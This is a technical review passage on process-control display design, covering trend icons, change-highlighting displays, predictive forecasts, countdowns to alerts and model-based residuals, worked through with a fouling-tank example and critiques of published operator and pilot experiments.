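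Making changes easier to see may also lead people to react to changes that mean nothing. In *Modeling the Effect of Trend Information on Human Failure Detection and Diagnosis*, a thesis on spacecraft displays, Owen (2010) had people watch for thruster failures in a simulated lunar lander, with a separate trend display in half the scenarios. With the display, people detected failures sooner and identified them more accurately, but their detection accuracy and identification speed did not improve. They also tended to raise more false alarms. Choosing a time window involves the same trade-off between speed and certainty. Performance also depended on the type of failure and the lander's trajectory, which Owen attributes to their effect on what people expected to see in normal operation. For example, a fast-falling fuel level would not alarm someone who expects the engine to be burning hard.

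### Icons that combine rate, deviation and worsening

An operator cannot judge from a rate alone whether a change is an improvement. If the tank is at 68% and should be at 60%, a rise makes matters worse. Smallman and Cook's Trendicon shows this along with the rate. A bar extends from a centre line to show how far the reading is from normal. A triangle points up or down with the trend, short "jet trails" behind it show the speed, and a bold outline marks a variable that is getting worse. The fill is grey and turns yellow or red when the variable reaches an alarm state.

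The rule for the outline is simple. A variable is worsening when it is moving away from its set point, the target value that the controller tries to hold:

(reading − set point) × rate of change > 0

Colour coding by alarm state cannot show whether a value is getting worse or recovering. At 82%, a tank's alarm light looks the same whether the level is still rising or is falling because an operator has already cleared the outlet. When several alarms are active at once, operators could waste time on values that are already returning to normal.

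*Systems and methods to graphically display process control system information* (Nixon, Cook and colleagues, 2018), a US patent that also lists Smallman as an inventor, describes many variations. A steady variable can be shown with an octagon, chosen because it resembles a stop sign, and an oscillating one with a wavy shape. Another version replaces the triangle with a box whose top edge slopes up or down, more steeply when the change is faster. In some versions, a second shaded section shows the alarm state the variable is heading toward. Operators can expand the icon to see the actual values, and then a full trend graph.

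The rule has two weaknesses. A level falling from 68% at 40 points an hour counts as improving for 12 minutes, until it passes its set point of 60%, although an operator would want to know about it immediately. The rule also applies only to variables that have a set point. In the fouling tank, the level stays exactly on its set point for three weeks, so its icon would look normal. The valve has no target opening, so its icon could not show worsening unless the designer had entered a normal position for it.

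Noise is also a problem because an icon doesn't show how certain its trend is. One tested version of the Trendicon calculated recent change from the previous 10 values. If it used a least-squares slope through 10 one-minute readings of the tank, the standard error would be 3.3 points an hour, and the triangle would point the wrong way about one time in nine during the rise. For a steady tank, it would point up or down at random. Showing no trend below a minimum rate would prevent most of these errors.

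### How well Trendicons work

In 2014 the Trendicon's developers published an experiment that compared it with digital values and trend graphs. Each participant used all three formats, with 4, 12 or 24 indicators on the screen, and tried to detect emerging deviations. With Trendicons, most detections came before the event became critical, whereas with the other two formats most came afterward. Participants needed very little training to use the Trendicons.

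The developers then estimated how many indicators a person could effectively oversee, and reported a nearly fivefold gain with Trendicons. They based this estimate on performance at the three display sizes, and no participant supervised five times as much equipment. The largest display had 24 indicators, so unless the estimate goes beyond that number, a fivefold gain implies that people could oversee only about five with the older formats. The measure also covers only detection. An operator must also diagnose and correct each problem, which takes just as long whichever icon revealed it, so the result probably doesn't justify giving each operator five times as many processes.

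Fisher-Rosemount Systems, the company seeking the patent on Trendicons, helped fund this experiment, as did the US Office of Naval Research. In April 2025 the company was granted a European patent, *Graphical Process Variable Trend Monitoring for a Process Control System*. In it, Nixon, Cook and colleagues (2025) argue that plant diagrams crowded with live values hide the trends in those values. A patent is evidence that a company thinks a design is worth protecting, but it does not add to the evidence that the design works.

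The poor result for trend graphs is surprising, since they contain all the information needed to anticipate a problem. The developers attribute it to slow visual search. To find a worsening variable among 24 graphs, an operator has to combine the slope of each line with its position, because a rising line is good below the normal value and bad above it. Searching for this combination takes longer than finding a single feature such as a bold outline, which the eye can pick out quickly.

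The same group tested this explanation in a later experiment with 24 students, who played the supervisor of a team of robot vacuum cleaners. Each screen showed 24 indicators of the robots' energy use, and 3, 6 or 9 of them were drifting toward a critical limit. The students had to pick the robot closest to a limit now, pick the one that would reach a limit next, and rank the next three. The pictures were static, like what someone sees when glancing at a display between other tasks.

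For this experiment the researchers improved the ordinary trend graph by fading its older history, adding a bar for the current deviation, and shading each graph according to its time to limit, with darker shading for less time. They calculated the time to limit from a least-squares line through the last 10 points. The students were faster and more accurate with these graphs than with ordinary ones in all the tasks. They were also more accurate with the original Trendicons than with ordinary graphs, but they were just as accurate with the improved graphs, and more accurate for the second and third places in the ranking. Adding the same shading to Trendicons improved them too. Students picked the next robot to reach a limit faster with the shaded icons than with the improved graphs, with no significant difference in accuracy.

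Trend graphs can therefore work better than the 2014 experiment suggested. Much of the other format's advantage seems to come from calculating the time to limit and making the most urgent indicators stand out, which a designer can also do with a trend graph. The graph also shows past values, which an operator can use to check whether the calculation is sensible.

The experiment favoured the shading, however. Every developing problem drifted at a constant slope, and the researchers worked out the correct answers by fitting a straight line to each one. The shading came from almost the same calculation, so it was bound to be a good guide. On the tank's valve, where the drift speeds up, the shading would have made the problem look less urgent than it was. Also, no screen had more than nine developing problems out of 24. In a plant-wide upset most variables may worsen at once, and bold outlines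 on nearly every icon would no longer show operators where to look first.

### Naive realism and what operators prefer

Participants in the 2014 experiment underestimated Trendicons at first. Trendicons' developers had seen similar misjudgements before and explained them with a theory called naive realism. According to this theory, people wrongly believe that they take in a scene fully and accurately just by looking at it, so they want displays that resemble the real world as closely as possible. They extract less from such displays than they expect.

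Smallman and Cook summarise the evidence, most of it from research for the US Navy. Both novices and experts said they preferred realistic three-dimensional icons of military craft, but they identified the craft more slowly and less accurately with them than with plainer symbols. The theory also covers realism in time. Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, point out that situation displays typically show only the current situation, so someone who looks away for a few minutes gets little help in finding out what has changed.

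*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) found that an instant replay tool, which showed the missed minutes at high speed, made people monitoring naval airspace worse at reporting important changes. They did far better when software picked out the changes for them, but again they underestimated how useful this would be. A live number on a plant diagram is just as realistic as a replay, and it also leaves the operator to find the changes.

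Naive realism is one possible explanation, but St. John and colleagues trace the appeal of instant replay to its familiarity as well as its realism, and the two are hard to separate. Participants may have underestimated Trendicons only because they had never used one. Naive realism also doesn't explain why trend graphs did so badly in 2014, since a graph of the past hour is hardly a realistic picture of the present. The visual search explanation fits that result better.

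Whatever their cause, the misjudgements are a reason not to choose a display by asking people which one they like. Nixon and colleagues go further and object to control systems that let operators configure their own screens. They argue that operators tend to add too many variables and use colour codes that colleagues cannot interpret, which matters most when someone calls for help in a crisis. Their company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a standard icon. But the nuclear operators who set up their own indicators and reminders were meeting needs that their control room designers had missed. A plant could reasonably let operators choose which variables to follow, and use performance tests to decide how to display them.

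### RevealFlow: making change itself visible

People often fail to notice a visible change when they are looking elsewhere or have too much to watch, an effect called change blindness. Digital control rooms may increase this risk because they put many instruments on screens that operators have to open one at a time. To address this problem, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that helps nuclear plants modernise their control rooms, proposed RevealFlow in 2016, a set of design principles for giving changes as much prominence as steady values on a display.

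A RevealFlow screen is mostly grey. Each variable has a small graph in an outline of the plant's pipes and equipment. The display ignores fluctuations within a deadband, a range around the steady value that the designer considers unimportant. Larger changes stand out in proportion to their size and stay highlighted, so an operator who was looking elsewhere can still find them. Slow drifts appear in shades of grey and rapid shifts in colour. The display also shows how the rate of change has developed over time. A level that climbs steadily makes a sloping line on a trend graph but a flat line on a graph of its rate, and the rate line rises if the climb speeds up.

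One disturbance in a plant can spread until dozens of variables are changing, so the researchers recommended emphasising the changes that came first and those of the highest priority to the plant. In the tank, the valve moves weeks before the level does, so a display that kept the order of changes would point toward the outlet. But the fouling is slow. The valve opens by less than 2 points a day during the first week, and RevealFlow would show this in an inconspicuous grey, if the movement exceeded the deadband at all. A planned start-up makes many variables change quickly, and could fill the display with colour when nothing is wrong. The operator then needs to know whether each variable is changing at the rate it should, and RevealFlow's four principles contain no rule for that comparison.

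The laboratory began building RevealFlow into an operator support system in its full-scale control room simulator. The software detects changes in the plant's variables and converts them to unitless measures, so that changes in pressure and flow can share one scale. At publication, the researchers had not yet compared the design with other displays, and they described its benefits as a hypothesis that needed extensive evaluation.

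## Showing forecasts

A predictive display shows a variable's forecast values beside its current reading, so the operator doesn't have to judge where a trend graph is heading. A time to limit is a simple forecast that assumes a constant rate of change. A fuller forecast can allow for a changing rate, a controller about to run out of valve travel, or an action the operator is considering. Most people who try predictive displays like them, but the displays help much more with some tasks than others.

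### How a predictive display works

The computer starts from the present state of the process, which for the tank means the level, the inflow and the largest flow the outlet can pass. It assumes how the inputs will behave, for example that the inflow will stay at 10 m³ an hour. It then runs a model of the process much faster than real time and draws the result. A moment later it discards the forecast and starts again from fresh readings.

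A digital model advances in small steps:

next level = level + (inflow − outflow) × length of step ÷ volume of tank

With one-minute steps, a five-hour forecast takes 300 of these sums, which is trivial for a modern computer. Forecast displays predate digital control rooms. Kelley proposed them in 1958, according to *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks* (Goillau, 1978), a Loughborough doctoral thesis that reviews two decades of research and adds five experiments. Ziebolz and Paynter had already used a fast model to guide an automatic controller, and Kelley showed the model's output to a person instead. In one of Kelley's designs, an analogue model ran 500 times faster than the real system and restarted every 20 milliseconds. Resetting took one millisecond, and the model covered the next 9.5 seconds in the other 19.

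The obvious way to draw a forecast is to extend the trend line past the present moment. A designer can also mark a single future point or put the forecast on the plant diagram. Yin, Wickens and colleagues studied the plant diagram approach in *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface* (2015). If past and future values share a screen, operators must be able to tell them apart. Yokogawa's *HMI of Mirror Plant for Facilitating Forecast of Plant Operation* notes the risk of confusing them in the company's own product, a simulator that shows forecasts on the screen operators already use to run the plant.

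A related aid, the quickened display, combines a variable's position, speed and acceleration into one error signal, which the operator tries to keep at zero. Operators can see what correction to make but not what the process is doing, and they may mistake the error signal for the actual state. Goillau's review reports that predictive displays reliably did better than quickened ones in direct comparisons. The difference is especially important for supervisors, because someone who only follows an error signal cannot notice that the automation is pursuing the wrong goal.

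### Straight lines and process models

The simplest forecast extends the present rate as a straight line. When the tank's outflow has dropped to 8 m³ an hour, the level is rising at 4 points an hour and the straight line reaches the alarm at 80% in five hours. But suppose the outlet is now fouling quickly and the outflow keeps falling by 1 m³/h each hour. The level after τ hours is then:

level = 60 + 4τ + τ²

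This reaches 80% after 2.9 hours. The tank is overflowing by 4.6 hours, but the straight-line forecast did not predict even the alarm until five hours.

The two forecasts are hard to tell apart over short periods. They differ by τ² points, which is a quarter of a point after half an hour, one point after an hour and four points after two. A straight line is therefore good enough for a short forecast of a slow process but can be badly wrong for a long one.

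Adding the acceleration gives a curve instead of a line. This is the start of a Taylor series, a standard way to approximate a function from its present value and its rates of change:

x(t + τ) ≈ x + x′τ + ½x″τ²

Here x is the present reading, x′ its rate of change and x″ the rate at which that rate is changing. For the tank, x″ is 2 points an hour per hour, and the formula gives exactly the right answer. But x″ is hard to measure. If a sensor reads the level every minute with independent noise of 0.5 points, a curve fitted to an hour of readings estimates x″ with a typical error of 1.7, nearly as large as the true value. Two hours of readings reduce the error to 0.3, but by then the alarm is only 54 minutes away.

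A process model can avoid this problem by using other readings. A flow meter on the outlet shows directly that the outflow is falling, so the computer doesn't need to infer it from a slight bend in the level. The model is even more useful during the slow fouling that comes first, when the level is still flat. While the controller holds the level steady, the model can calculate how much the outlet could pass with its valve wide open:

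outlet capacity = inflow ÷ valve opening

After a week of steady fouling the valve is 60% open, so the capacity is 10 ÷ 0.6, or 16.7 m³/h, which is 3.3 m³/h less than a week ago. The valve will be fully open when the capacity has fallen by another 6.7 m³/h, to 10 m³/h, which will take 14 days at the same rate. A straight line through the valve openings gives 23 days, because it assumes that the opening changes at a constant rate. The model's forecast of 14 days is correct because the outlet's capacity is what falls steadily.

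In 1966, Bernotat and Widlok sorted forecasts by how much information they use. The simplest only extend past values mathematically. More accurate ones also account for how the controlled system responds, and the most accurate add outside influences that designers can foresee, such as a planned increase in a tank's inflow. Goillau expected the second type to be enough for most practical purposes, because frequent updates limit the harm from unexpected disturbances.

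Plants also use statistical forecasts that need no physical description of the process. *Design and Applications of Trend Monitoring System for Critical Process Variables* describes a system that forecasts important plant variables with an autoregressive model and raises an alarm based on the predicted value. An autoregressive model calculates the next value as a weighted sum of recent ones, then uses the result to calculate the following one. Its weights come from past data. If those data cover only normal running, in which the tank's level always drifted back to 60%, the model will tend to forecast a return to 60% from any starting point, even when the level is climbing because the outlet is blocked.

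### What the forecast assumes about the operator

An accurate model can still give a misleading forecast if the operator does something the forecast did not assume. Warner states in *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, a report for NASA, that the predicted response depends on assumptions about future control inputs and disturbances. The forecast for the tank varies widely with the assumption used.

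| Assumption | Time until the level reaches the alarm |
|---|---|
| Inflow and outflow stay as they are | 5 hours |
| Outlet keeps fouling and the operator does nothing | 2.9 hours |
| Outlet keeps fouling and the operator halves the inflow in two hours | 6 hours |
| Outlet keeps fouling and the operator halves the inflow now | 7.5 hours |

The last row also depends on the automatic controller. With the inflow halved to 5 m³/h, the outlet can at first pass more than comes in, so the controller closes the valve slightly and holds the level at 60%. The level starts to climb only after three hours, when the outlet can no longer pass 5 m³/h. A model that left out the controller would show the level dipping to 51% and predict the alarm at 8.4 hours. A supervisor who saw that forecast and then watched the level stay flat might think the model, or the plant, had gone wrong.

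Forecasts usually assume, as in Goillau's displays of continuous processes, that the operator leaves the controls where they are, so the forecast changes as soon as the operator moves one. Kelley also considered forecasts that assume the operator returns the control to neutral or moves it to an extreme. One submarine display showed the depth error that would result from full rise, full dive and centred controls, so the crew could see the limits of what they could achieve.

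A display can also let operators try an action on the model before they take it on the plant. In the tank example, an operator could compare the last two rows of the table and see that waiting two hours reduces the time gained by an hour and a half. In 1977 the chemical company ICI was developing such a program for a plant that made soda ash. It forecast the stock in five storage tanks up to 12 hours ahead, partly so that operators could work out how to shut the plant down without emptying or overfilling any of them. Warner found this exploratory method slightly better than a forecast tied directly to the live controls, though the difference was not significant. Goillau warned against using it when decisions must be quick. It suits slow processes, in which taking a minute to use the model makes little difference.

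### How far ahead to look and how often to update

The prediction span is how far ahead the display forecasts. It should at least cover the time an operator needs to respond. If calling out a crew and clearing the tank's outlet takes two hours, a one-hour forecast would show the alarm too late to prevent it. But a longer span also includes more of the period when the model is likely to be wrong.

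Experiments on vehicles have produced conflicting advice about how far ahead a display should predict. Kelley recommended 25 to 30 seconds for a sluggish submarine and 5 seconds for a helicopter, but Dey and Johannsen concluded that faster control tasks need longer spans. In Rouse's 1970 aircraft guidance task, people did worse with 40 seconds than with 20, because they spent time correcting distant errors that would never have happened. In a simulated jet landing, Kennedy and colleagues found that control improved sharply as the span grew from 5 to 20 seconds. When the same people returned for a second experiment, spans of 10, 20 and 30 seconds made no difference. Practice may have taught them to use the nearer part of the predicted path, which all three displays showed.

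Goillau had students keep two meters within limits and varied the span, the quality of the model, the amount of unpredictable disturbance and how fast the meters responded. With a perfect model, the best span shortened as disturbances grew and the meters became faster. With simple extrapolation, disturbances had little effect on the best span, and longer spans worked better unless the meters moved too fast. Goillau concluded that earlier researchers had disagreed because their systems differed in speed, disturbance and quality of model. That seems plausible, and it means a span that suits one process may not suit another.

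Uncertainty also made a long forecast less useful in a scheduling task. In another of Goillau's experiments, students assigned steel ingots to soaking pits, the furnaces that heat ingots before rolling. When ingots arrived exactly on schedule, students made 40% more errors if the display showed only a quarter of the usual forecast span. When arrival times were uncertain, the span had no reliable effect on errors. Students made more errors with moderate uncertainty, but did somewhat better again with high uncertainty because they stopped using the forecast as intended.

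Frequent updates can make up for a crude model. The table tracks a straight-line forecast of the fast-fouling tank, assuming the computer has the exact current rate.

| Time since the level began to rise | Level | Straight-line time to alarm | True time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 60% | 5 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 1 hour | 65% | 2.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 hours | 72% | 1 hour | 0.9 hours |

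The forecast corrects itself, but an operator who looked once at the start and planned to come back in four hours would return to a tank well above its alarm limit. The forecast doesn't have to update very often. McCoy and Frost reduced updates from continuous to once every 50 seconds with no apparent effect on performance. For a process that changes over hours, a new forecast every minute is more than enough.

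### Controlling a process

Predictive displays have worked best in tasks where a person manually controls something slow or complicated. The forecast shows the operator the effect of a change before it appears in the process. Without the forecast, people tend to keep adding correction because nothing seems to be happening, and then overshoot.

Forecasts have often helped beginners most. In a simulated lunar landing that Goillau describes, a typist with a predictive display did better after a few tries than test pilots and astronauts without one. In Kelley's simulation of a fast submarine, levelling out after a change of depth was easy with a predictive display and virtually impossible without it. But Rouse and Bernotat found that people with and without forecasts eventually performed similarly; the forecasts had mainly helped people reach that level sooner. An experiment on novices may therefore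 overstate the benefit to operators who have run the same plant for years.

In remote control, a forecast can make up for a communication delay. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* describes displays for people who drive vehicles from a distance using delayed video. These displays use the driver's commands and a model of the vehicle's motion to predict ahead, typically by a few hundred milliseconds. Because the video is out of date, the prediction is in effect an estimate of the present. Arnold and Braisted tested the principle in 1963 with a simulated lunar vehicle, setting the prediction span equal to the transmission delay. Drivers did about as well as they did with no delay.

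The most relevant results for process plants come from Goillau's own experiments. In the two-meter task, simple extrapolation reduced the time outside limits by up to 40%, and a perfect model reduced it by up to 70%. When the meters responded slowly, the two kinds of forecast worked about equally well, although extrapolation required more control effort. In an earlier pilot study with a simulated chemical reactor, students made less product with the extrapolated forecast than with none. Goillau had not smoothed the readings enough before calculating their rates of change.

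Goillau then tried a forecast display with experienced operators at Warren Spring, a British research laboratory. They ran a real reactor vessel, pipes and instruments, while a computer simulated the chemical reaction. A modified paper recorder had one pen for the current value and three for the values forecast 10, 20 and 30 seconds ahead. The pens lined up one above another when the process was steady and fanned out when it began to drift. The forecasts came from extending straight lines through smoothed readings, and were updated every 10 seconds.

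Four operators used the pens to forecast temperature, and their average profit per batch rose from £80 to £138. For the four who forecast acidity, it rose from £70 to £78, which was not significant. Temperature changes slowly and smoothly, so a straight line can follow it. Acidity changes faster, and one operator gave up on the acidity forecast because the 30-second pen kept drifting.

The operators, however, said that the temperature forecast was of little practical use because the temperature did not vary enough to need one, and several had asked for the acidity forecast. Goillau suggested that they had used the temperature pens without being aware of it, but the trial offers no direct evidence of that. The profit figure also has weaknesses, because there were only four operators, the size of the gain depended partly on whether they used the pens first or second, and they saw their scores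 and competed with one another. Even so, all four did better with the temperature forecast, and the setting was much closer to a working plant than in most of the experiments.

Forecasts help less when people are already overloaded, and supervisors may have no time to look at them when they most need help. When Rouse's participants had to guide three aircraft at once instead of one, the predicted paths no longer improved their performance. Participants came to use the paths only for checking, and ignored them completely at the busiest moments.

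### Estimating the time to an alert

Supervisors usually do more watching than controlling, and often want to know only how long they have before something goes wrong. Trujillo's 1994 experiment tested a predictive dial for this purpose, along with the dial that marked the value from five seconds earlier. On the predictive dial, a diamond showed where the needle would be in five seconds. The prediction was always exactly right, but the 18 airline pilots did not know this.

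The pilots rated the predictive dial highest, at 2.2 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 0.6 for the history dial. They also felt more confident with the predictive dial than with a plain dial and thought it took less effort. But with the predictive dial, their estimates of the time to the alert were wrong by about 20 seconds on average, slightly but significantly more than the 18 seconds with the plain dial. The errors with the predictive and history dials did not differ significantly.

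Part of the reason is that a five-second forecast is little help in predicting an alert 20 to 80 seconds away. The pilots still had to calculate the time to the alert from the gap between needle and mark, as they did with the history dial. In two-thirds of the trials the needle was slowing by the end, so this calculation gave too short a time. Pilots allowed for the slowing, but not enough. Most said they would have preferred the mark to show a forecast further ahead, about 10 seconds on average instead of five.

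The experiment also left out the situation in which a predictive mark might help most. On a working gauge, the mark could warn pilots by entering the alert range before the needle does. Trujillo made sure that the mark had never reached that range by the time the pilots had to answer, to avoid giving the predictive dial an unfair advantage. The result is therefore evidence that people extrapolate badly from a short forecast, but weaker evidence about a forecast long enough to reach the limit.

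With a countdown, supervisors don't have to calculate how much time is left. *Pilot Mental Workload with Predictive System Status Information* (Trujillo, 1998) tested a countdown in a flight simulator with 12 airline pilots on a route from Washington to Paris. Each pilot had one of three versions of the alerting screen. The first showed only ordinary alerts. The second showed in advance that a value was rising or falling abnormally, with messages such as "CABIN ALT INC" for the cabin altitude. The third showed the time left, as in "CABIN ALT 7MIN". The forecasts were always correct.

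Pilots rated their workload at 28 out of 100 with ordinary alerts, 43 with the direction message and 40 with the countdown. Only the difference between 28 and 43 was statistically significant. Pilots with either kind of advance message also rated their awareness of the aircraft's systems lower than pilots with ordinary alerts did. Only about four pilots used each version, so these comparisons could partly reflect differences between the pilots.

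A higher workload is not necessarily a bad result, because pilots who know about a fault have more to do than pilots who don't. A related analysis found that pilots with advance information opened checklists and diverted to other airports earlier. They had no procedure for an alert that had not happened yet, so they had to decide for themselves what to do. In the oil-leak scenario, the only way to slow the loss was to shut down the engine, and the rules for twin-engined flights over the ocean then required diverting. A pilot who learned of the leak 15 minutes early had to decide whether to shut down an engine that was still running normally, while a pilot who waited for the alert could follow a checklist. Trujillo expected training and written procedures to reduce the workload, but the experiment did not test either.

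An experiment ten years later is consistent with that. In *Predictive Information* (2008), Trujillo, Bruneau and Press asked 12 people, half of them private pilots, to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching three simulated aircraft systems for a fault, then to correct the fault by following a checklist. With a countdown to the alert, they noticed faults after 33 seconds on average, compared with 64 without it, and started the checklist about 30 seconds sooner. They also said that working out what had failed took roughly half the mental effort. Every forecast was accurate, as in 1998.

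The countdown's position made little difference. Trujillo and colleagues put it either at the start of the alert range on the gauge or at the end of a text message among the alerts. People remembered the remaining time better when it was on the gauge, but the text message was slightly better for diagnosis, perhaps because it also named the faulty part.

It is not clear how much of the 31 seconds came from the countdown itself. People busy with a joystick would probably have noticed any new message, even one without a time, sooner than a slowly moving gauge. Comparing the countdown with a plain early message would have separated the two effects. But a forecast that attracts attention before the alarm is useful to a supervisor with other work to do, whether the benefit comes from the predicted time or just from the appearance of a new message.

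### Diagnosing a fault

Forecasts seem to help least when the operator has to work out why something is going wrong. An operator who sees a forecast that the tank will reach 80% in 2.9 hours can judge how urgent the problem is, but can't tell that the outlet is blocked, because too much inflow or a faulty controller could cause the same rise.

In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested alarm forecasts with 61 chemical engineering students. The students watched a simulated column that separates propane from heavier hydrocarbons. It had 23 measured variables, eight of them with alarms. In each run, a fault such as a failing pump or a loss of hot oil set off a series of alarms, and the student chose a cause from a list. Every student worked both with ordinary alarms and with a system called Early Warning,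 which listed the alarms it predicted would soon occur and the number of seconds until each.

Students took an average of 124 seconds to reach a diagnosis with early warnings and 144 seconds without them. The warnings came about 28 seconds before the alarms, and some students appear to have used that time to check trends. In the pump scenario, mouse clicks showed that 17 of the 31 students with warnings opened the trend graph for the first variable affected, eight of them before its alarm sounded.

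Students diagnosed faults no more accurately with the warnings than without them. On a scale from 0 to 1, with half marks for a wrong cause in the right part of the plant, they averaged 0.65 with warnings and 0.70 without, and the difference was not significant. Adhitya and colleagues point out that the warnings contained the same information as the alarms, only sooner. That information was not always enough to identify the cause. Loss of hot oil and a fouled heater, for example, triggered the same three alarms in the same order. To tell them apart, a student had to notice that the flow of hot oil had stopped, which a forecast of the alarms would not show.

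Early warnings may even have hurt the weaker students. Adhitya and colleagues ranked the students by total score and looked separately at the top and bottom thirds. The low scorers' accuracy fell from 0.46 without warnings to 0.29 with them, while the high scorers averaged 0.94 in both conditions. The researchers gave no significance test for this subgroup result. The published standard deviations put the drop at roughly two standard errors, which is weak evidence for a group formed after the scores were known. The high scorers' accuracy could hardly have differed between conditions, because a student needed at least 3.5 points out of 4 to be in that group.

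If the drop among low scorers is real, haste could explain it. A student who sees several predicted alarms may settle on a cause before the readings that would rule it out have changed. The experiment did not reward speed more than accuracy, or accuracy more than speed, and the students could not act on their diagnoses. In a plant, a diagnosis made 20 seconds sooner helps little if the operator then repairs the wrong thing, but it could help a great deal if every candidate cause calls for the same response, such as cutting the feed.

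In the experiment with a simulated power plant, showing past trends shortened response times with and without forecasts, so the result doesn't establish that adding forecasts to past trends helped. An operator who can already see that a line is rising may need only a rough idea of where it is going.

### Forecasts from digital twins

A digital twin is a model of a particular facility or machine that is kept up to date with live data. Once it closely matches the present state, running it ahead produces a forecast. Such forecasts now appear in different kinds of workplace and look much further ahead than the few seconds covered by early cockpit displays. *Dynamic, adaptive and modular Digital Twin framework for resource-efficient Controlled Environment Agriculture* describes a digital twin of an indoor lettuce farm. Its screen plots the plants' expected growth hour by hour for the next three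 and a half days, near a record of the past day's temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* reports that the French electricity grid operator RTE has a system with a model that forecasts conditions for the next 48 hours.

Long forecasts like these support planning more than quick reactions. A grid operator who expects a line to overload tomorrow afternoon can postpone maintenance today. Assumptions about inputs also matter more over two days than over 30 seconds, since the weather, demand and other people's decisions have time to change. The lettuce farm and grid papers show that such forecasts are technically feasible, but not that operators make better decisions with them.

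One test with supervisors of automated vehicles found no clear benefit from forecasts. In *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness*, 24 operators monitored eight missions with several robots, using a conventional or a virtual reality interface, each with and without predictive components. The predictive components had a negative effect in the conventional interface and a positive one in virtual reality, but neither effect was statistically significant. Virtual reality itself significantly improved awareness of the situation and reduced workload. Forecasts for several robots give operators many more things to look at, which may have cancelled some of the benefit, as with Rouse's three aircraft.

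*Self‐Driving Development of Perfusion Processes for Monoclonal Antibody Production* describes a screen for bioreactors, vessels in which living cells make drugs. Its designers worked with the technicians who would use it. Each day, the system checks whether its model predicts that an important variable will break a limit, and notifies the user if so. Another page compares the model's past predictions for a run with the actual results. An operator of the fouling tank could use the same comparison. If the display kept its straight-line forecast from an hour ago, it would show a predicted level of 64% beside an actual 65%. A one-point difference could be noise, but if the next hour's forecast was also a point too low, the operator would have reason to suspect that the outflow was still falling and that the alarm would come sooner than forecast.

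## Showing expected against actual values

A residual is the actual reading minus the expected value. The expected value can come from an earlier forecast, or from a model that calculates what a variable should be now from other readings taken at the same moment. Between 1990 and 1993, NASA published three experiments that tested the second method with pilots watching for engine faults.

### Calculating a residual

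Suppose the inflow to the tank rises from 10 to 12 m³ an hour, and the controller opens the outlet valve from 50% to 60% to match. Nothing is wrong, but the valve is now outside its normal range of 44% to 56%, which the system computed during a month of steady inflow.

A system that calculates residuals first measures the conditions that affect the variable, in this case the inflow, and uses them to compute the expected value. A clean outlet passes 20 m³ an hour with the valve fully open, so the valve should be 60% open to pass 12 m³ an hour. The actual opening is also 60%, so the residual (actual minus expected) is zero. If the outlet had lost a sixth of its capacity, the valve would have to be 72% open to pass the same flow, and the residual would be +12 percentage points.

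The system then scales the residual, dividing it by the instrument's full range or by the residual's standard deviation during normal running, and draws the result, typically as a bar that extends up or down from a zero line. A row of these bars looks much like the frozen normal profile that Goodstein and colleagues proposed, except that the expected value represented by zero changes with the operating conditions.

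A good model also makes smaller faults visible. If the inflow normally swings between 8 and 12 m³ an hour, the valve swings between 40% and 60%, and a fixed normal range has to be at least that wide. The residual might stay within 2 percentage points of zero. A fault that moves the valve by 5 percentage points would stand out in the residual but could easily leave the valve within the fixed range.

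The expected and actual values have to refer to the same moment. When the inflow jumps from 10 to 12 m³ an hour, the expected opening jumps to 60% at once, but the valve takes time to get there. Until it does, the display shows a residual of up to −10 points even though nothing is wrong. A designer can include the delay in the model or ignore brief residuals, but ignoring them also delays the detection of real faults.

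### Balances, regression and learned models

A physical balance uses the fact that whatever flows into the tank must either flow out or stay there:

expected level = earlier level + 100 × (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ volume of tank

If the meters have shown an inflow of 10 m³ an hour and an outflow of 8 m³ an hour for two hours, the tank should have gained 4 m³, which is 8% of its 50 m³ capacity. A level that started at 60% should now be 68%. If the gauge still reads 60%, the residual (actual minus expected) is −8 percentage points.

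A balance needs no past data and works in conditions the plant has never been in, but small meter errors add up. An inflow meter that reads 1% high adds an extra 0.1 m³ an hour to the balance, and after a day the expected level is almost 5 points too high. The system can limit this error by restarting the balance regularly, for example by always starting from the level measured two hours ago.

The length of that period determines how small a leak the balance can reveal. The difference between two level readings has noise of about 0.7 points. Over two hours, a leak of 0.5 m³ an hour produces a residual of −2 points, about three times the noise. Over 12 hours, a leak of 0.1 m³ an hour produces −2.4 points, but the 1% meter error can produce the same residual. A longer period therefore stops helping once the leak is as small as the meter error.

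Regression fits an equation to past readings instead. For the valve, records from normal running would give roughly:

expected valve opening = 5 × inflow

Finding the factor of 5 doesn't require knowing the outlet's capacity, but the records must cover the conditions in which operators will use the equation. For example, at an inflow of 22 m³ an hour, the equation gives an opening of 110%, which is impossible. Equations with squares and cubes fit curved relationships better, but their errors can grow much faster outside the range of the data.

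A model can also learn the normal combinations of many variables. A simple version finds the past moments most like the present and averages their readings. More elaborate versions use a neural network trained to reproduce normal data. These models suit equipment that is hard to describe with equations, but an operator will find it harder to check where an expected value came from.

Learned models can also spread a fault from one variable to another. Suppose the inflow is 12 m³ an hour and the valve is 72% open because of fouling. If the model searches for similar moments using both readings, weighted equally, the closest normal match is an inflow of 13.2 m³ an hour with the valve 66% open. The valve's residual is only +6 points instead of +12, and the healthy inflow meter appears to read 1.2 m³ an hour too low. Searching by inflow alone avoids this, but the designer must decide in advance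 which readings to trust. All three kinds of model also become outdated when the equipment changes.

### Why a residual does not identify the fault

The residual of −8 points means that the tank is leaking or that the gauge or at least one of the two flow meters is reading wrong. At least four faults would produce this residual.

| Fault | True level | What is really flowing |
|---|---|---|
| Level gauge stuck at 60% | 68% | 10 m³/h in, 8 m³/h out |
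| Leak of 2 m³/h | 60% | 10 m³/h in, 8 m³/h through the outlet, 2 m³/h through the leak |
| Outflow meter reads 2 m³/h too low | 60% | 10 m³/h in, 10 m³/h out |
| Inflow meter reads 2 m³/h too high | 60% | 8 m³/h in, 8 m³/h out |

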